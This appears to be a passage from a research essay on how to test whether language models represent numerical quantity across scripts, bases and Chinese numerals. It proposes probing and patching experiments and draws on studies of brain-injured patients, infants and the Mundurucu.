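Western, Arabic-Indic, Devanagari and positional Chinese numerals have the same base and place values. A model could therefore treat them alike by representing their digits in order, without representing the number as a whole. Changing the base separates these possibilities because it changes the digits but not the number. For example, 1729 is written as 3301 in base 8. The last column of the table gives the number's base-10 logarithm, which a simple magnitude code might represent.

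| Numeral | Last digit as written | Last digit of the decimal value | Place on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1729 | 9 | 9 | 3.24 |
| १७२९ | 9 | 9 | 3.24 |
| 3301 in base 8 | 1 | 9 | 3.24 |
| 3301 in base 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.52 |

The number 1,729 can be written as 1729, as १७२९ in Devanagari digits, or as 3301 in base 8. A code for the digits as written would represent the base 8 numeral the same way as the decimal 3301, a number almost twice as large. A code for the decimal digits of the value would represent the last digit of all three as 9. A magnitude code would place all three at the same point.

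The base 8 numeral doesn't distinguish a decimal-value code from a magnitude code, because both link it to 1729. The codes can be distinguished by which numbers they place near 1729. In a magnitude code, 1730 is closer to 1729 than 9729 is, whereas in a decimal code that gave every digit equal weight, 9729 would be closer.

Divisibility by 7 is a useful property for this test because it is easier to see in base 8 than in decimal. Whether a number is odd is useless here, since 8 and 10 are both even and the last digit settles it in either base. A base 8 numeral is divisible by 7 exactly when the sum of its digits is. In base 8, 1729 is written 3301, and those digits add up to 7. Its decimal digits add up to 19, which doesn't show that 1729 is 7 × 247. A model that worked from the written digits could therefore do better on this question in base 8, whereas one that had already converted both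 numerals to the same code should do equally well on both.

Failure in base 8 would mean little, since the conversion takes several multiplications and few people could see at a glance that 3301 in base 8 is 1,729. The model may have misread the numeral, which is also possible for the ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected in bases 4 and 8. Success would be much more informative, provided the model answered without writing out the conversion.

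Whether a decimal-value code represents quantity depends on how "representing quantity" is defined. McCloskey's abstract code is decimal, and would represent 1729 as {1}10EXP3, {7}10EXP2, {2}10EXP1, {9}10EXP0. This specifies a quantity as long as the system uses 10EXP3 to mean a thousand and not just as a label for the fourth place from the right.

Decimal structure also affects how people judge size. They compare 42 with 57 faster than 47 with 62, although both pairs differ by 15. In the first pair, the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit, while in the second it has the smaller units digit. The effect is smaller with number words. People understand quantities despite this effect, so the decimal periods found in language models don't show that the models lack that understanding.

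### Chinese numerals and groups of ten thousand

Multiplicative Chinese numerals test whether a model derives powers of ten or only matches digits to places. The numeral 一千七百二十九 reads as "one thousand, seven hundreds, two tens and nine", which is close to McCloskey's code written out in characters.

A model could convert 一千七百二十九 to 1,729 by deleting the characters for thousand, hundred and ten, then converting the remaining 一七二九 digit by digit. This shortcut fails for 1,009, which is written 一千零九, with a single zero (零) for the two empty places. Deleting the 千 leaves 一零九, or 109. Tests should therefore include numbers with zeros inside them.

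Chinese also differs from English in grouping larger numbers by ten thousands (万) instead of thousands. The number 17,290,000 is 一千七百二十九万, literally 1,729 ten-thousands. English divides it into 17 million and 290 thousand, so 1,729 no longer appears as a group.

Because 万 comes after the number it multiplies, it is also useful for studying a model's internal states. If the tokeniser makes 万 a separate token, the states before it can't reflect it, so they are the same in the numerals for 1,729 and 17,290,000. A probe for value should give 1,729 at the 九 and 17,290,000 one token later. Each new digit in a Western numeral multiplies the value so far by ten and adds to it, whereas 万 multiplies it by ten thousand in one step.

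Mistakes on Chinese numerals could show whether the model depends on English grouping by thousands. If it treated 万 (ten thousand) as a thousand, it would read the Chinese numeral for 17,290,000 as 1,729,000. But Chinese numerals are decimal too, so even perfect transfer to them wouldn't show whether the model uses a decimal-value code or a magnitude code.

### Small and familiar numbers

A model could learn that २७ and 27 match from texts that contain both, the same way it learns a pair of words. There are only 100 whole numbers below 100, so it could memorise every match. Memorising matches for all 9,000 four-digit numbers would take far more examples, and most of those numbers rarely appear in Devanagari.

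The evidence for shared codes comes largely from small numbers. Gould and colleagues used Roman numerals up to XII, Hu and colleagues used 1 to 9, and Levy and Geva used number words up to fifty. Research on people and monkeys has a similar limit. Many of the experiments on people use single digits, and the monkeys learned only 1 to 4.

Even 1729 is a poor choice for a test. It is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³), and a well-known story connects it with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, so Hindi texts about him probably contain १७२९. Recent years, such as 1947, have the same problem. A number like 6384 is safer, and researchers should report results separately for common and rare numerals of the same length.

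A code that worked only for familiar numbers would limit the claim of invariance, but it wouldn't show that the model has no grasp of quantity. Dale Cohen's reply to Cohen Kadosh and Walsh describes a comparable limit in people. Most college students understand decimals between 0 and 1 well enough to put them in order, but many make mistakes when they compare decimals with relative frequencies.

### Failures of reading and writing

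A model can also fail on a script even though it represents the quantities correctly. McCloskey describes a man with carbon monoxide poisoning whose written answers were misleading in this way. He wrote "two hundred forty-two" as 20042 and "two thousand five hundred" as 2000500, but he always knew which of two spoken numbers was larger and could pick the right numeral from a list.

Having the model answer a comparison with "first" or "second", or choose between four printed answers, would avoid the writing problem in Reddy and colleagues' test.

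Some reading errors can be identified from the wrong answers they produce. Another patient, asked for 721 + 36, multiplied instead and correctly got 25,956. If a model misread the ७ in २७ + १५ as a 1 but added correctly, it would answer 36, the sum of 21 and 15. Checking wrong answers against such misreadings would show how often the model had calculated correctly with the wrong numbers.

The comparison with patients is limited because McCloskey assumes that a patient had a normal system before the injury, so whatever still works is part of that system. A model that fails in Devanagari may never have learned to connect the script to anything, so its failure isn't evidence that it represents quantity. Without further tests, almost any failure could be attributed to reading or writing, and the claim that a model represents quantity would be impossible to refute. To support the claim, a researcher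 has to remove the reading or writing problem and show that the same model then succeeds on the same numerals.

Tests of translation and calculation should use the same version of a model, because companies update their models. Testing at different times caused a similar problem with a patient known as HY. In the first test, HY was at chance when judging which of two number words was larger. Months later, HY could match "seven" with 7. Together, the results suggested that HY could translate numbers without understanding them, but by the time of the matching test HY was also right on 40 of 42 comparisons.

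McCloskey also warns against averaging over patients, because different kinds of damage can produce similar scores. Averaging over language models has the same problem, since one model may make errors in reading digits and another in writing them, and their average would describe neither.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what the rival accounts predict for Western and Devanagari digits. It splits the shared decimal-digit account in two, depending on whether the code follows the written digits or the decimal value. The patching column assumes that the researcher copies only the directions that encode the value of Western numerals.

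| Account | Accuracy | Probe trained on Western digits | Patching from Devanagari | 3301 in base 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | Can differ widely, with failures on different sums | Fails in every layer | The answer doesn't follow the Devanagari value | No link to 1729 |
| Pivot notation | Lower where conversion fails or comes too late | Fails in early layers, works after conversion | Works only with states from after conversion | Linked to 1729 only if the model converts the base |
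| Shared code for written digits | Similar once the model recognises the digits; mistakes in single digits | Reads each digit, but not multiplicative Chinese | Replaces single digits | Same as decimal 3301 |
| Shared code for decimal value | As above, and also similar for multiplicative Chinese | Reads each digit, including in multiplicative Chinese | Replaces single digits at the right power of ten | Last digit is 9 |
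| Shared magnitude code | Similar; mistakes close to the right answer | Reads approximate size, but not the last digit | Moves the answer to about the right size | Same place as 1729 |

Accuracy is the least useful column because trouble reading or writing numerals can lower it under any of these accounts. Probes and patching can separate the first two accounts from the rest, but only if the researcher tests early layers as well as late ones, because a model with a pivot looks the same as one with a shared code after a successful conversion.

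Several of these accounts can be true of the same model. Probes for digits and for magnitude might both transfer, so finding one code doesn't rule out the other.

### Order, ratio, succession and the size of sets

Invariance alone leaves open a shuffle $\pi$ of the numbers. If the model also has to represent which of two numbers is larger, the only possible $\pi$ is the one that leaves every number in place. Adding comparisons to the training of Riemenschneider and Frank's small models had part of this effect.

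The letters of the alphabet have an order, but they aren't quantities. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh cite an experiment in which people learned invented digits without any link to quantity and still showed effects usually associated with numbers. The interference between a numeral's value and its physical size also has a counterpart in the names of animals. A distance effect in a language model would therefore be evidence that the model represents order, but wouldn't be enough to show that it represents quantity.

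Preserving ratios is a stricter requirement than preserving order. Squaring every number keeps the order but turns a ratio of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. A model that represents ratios should treat १७२९ (1729) and 3458 as related in the same way as 5 and 10. Infants have a rough version of this ability, since whether they can tell two large sets of dots apart depends on the ratio between the numbers of dots.

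How people space numbers can depend on the notation. Researchers asked members of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words, to place numbers from 1 to 10 on a line. Those with more schooling spaced Portuguese number words evenly, but squeezed the larger numbers together when they heard Mundurucu words or saw dots. The order was the same in both cases. A study of two scripts should therefore compare the spacing of the numbers as well as their order.

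In succession, each whole number is followed by exactly one other, the number one greater. The successor of १७२९ is १७३०. In base 8, 3302 follows 3301, but 3310 follows 3307, so a model can't always change only the last digit. Correct answers wouldn't be enough to show that a model represents succession, because Gould and colleagues' successor heads also turn Monday into Tuesday, which isn't one more than Monday. The model also has to connect the next numeral with adding one item to a set.

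Number words get their meaning from the sizes of sets. In their reply to Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, Cantlon and colleagues describe numerical abstraction as recognising that three elephants are as many as three umbrellas and fewer than ten gunshots. Infants and animals can make such comparisons without numerals, and children learn number symbols later. In a study of 138 children aged four and five, they were much better at adding marbles in front of them than at answering questions like "How many are three and three together?"

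A researcher could give a language model a list of seven names, or a picture of seven dots if it accepts images. They would then copy the state that represents the count into the model as it processes "4 + 2 =", replacing the state for the 4, and check whether the answer changes to 9. If the state for ७ had the same effect, the model would have connected a Devanagari digit with the size of a set. A probe alone wouldn't be enough to show this, as Dai and Fan's counting tests showed.

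Nobody recognises 1,729 dots on sight, so it would be unfair to require a model to link १७२९ directly to a set of that size. People know how large the number is because they have learned which small numerals go with which small sets, that each number is one more than the last, and what each place is worth. A fair test in Devanagari would check whether the model connects ३ with three things, moves to ४ when one more is added, and treats the १ in १७२९ as worth ten times as much as a १ one place to its right.
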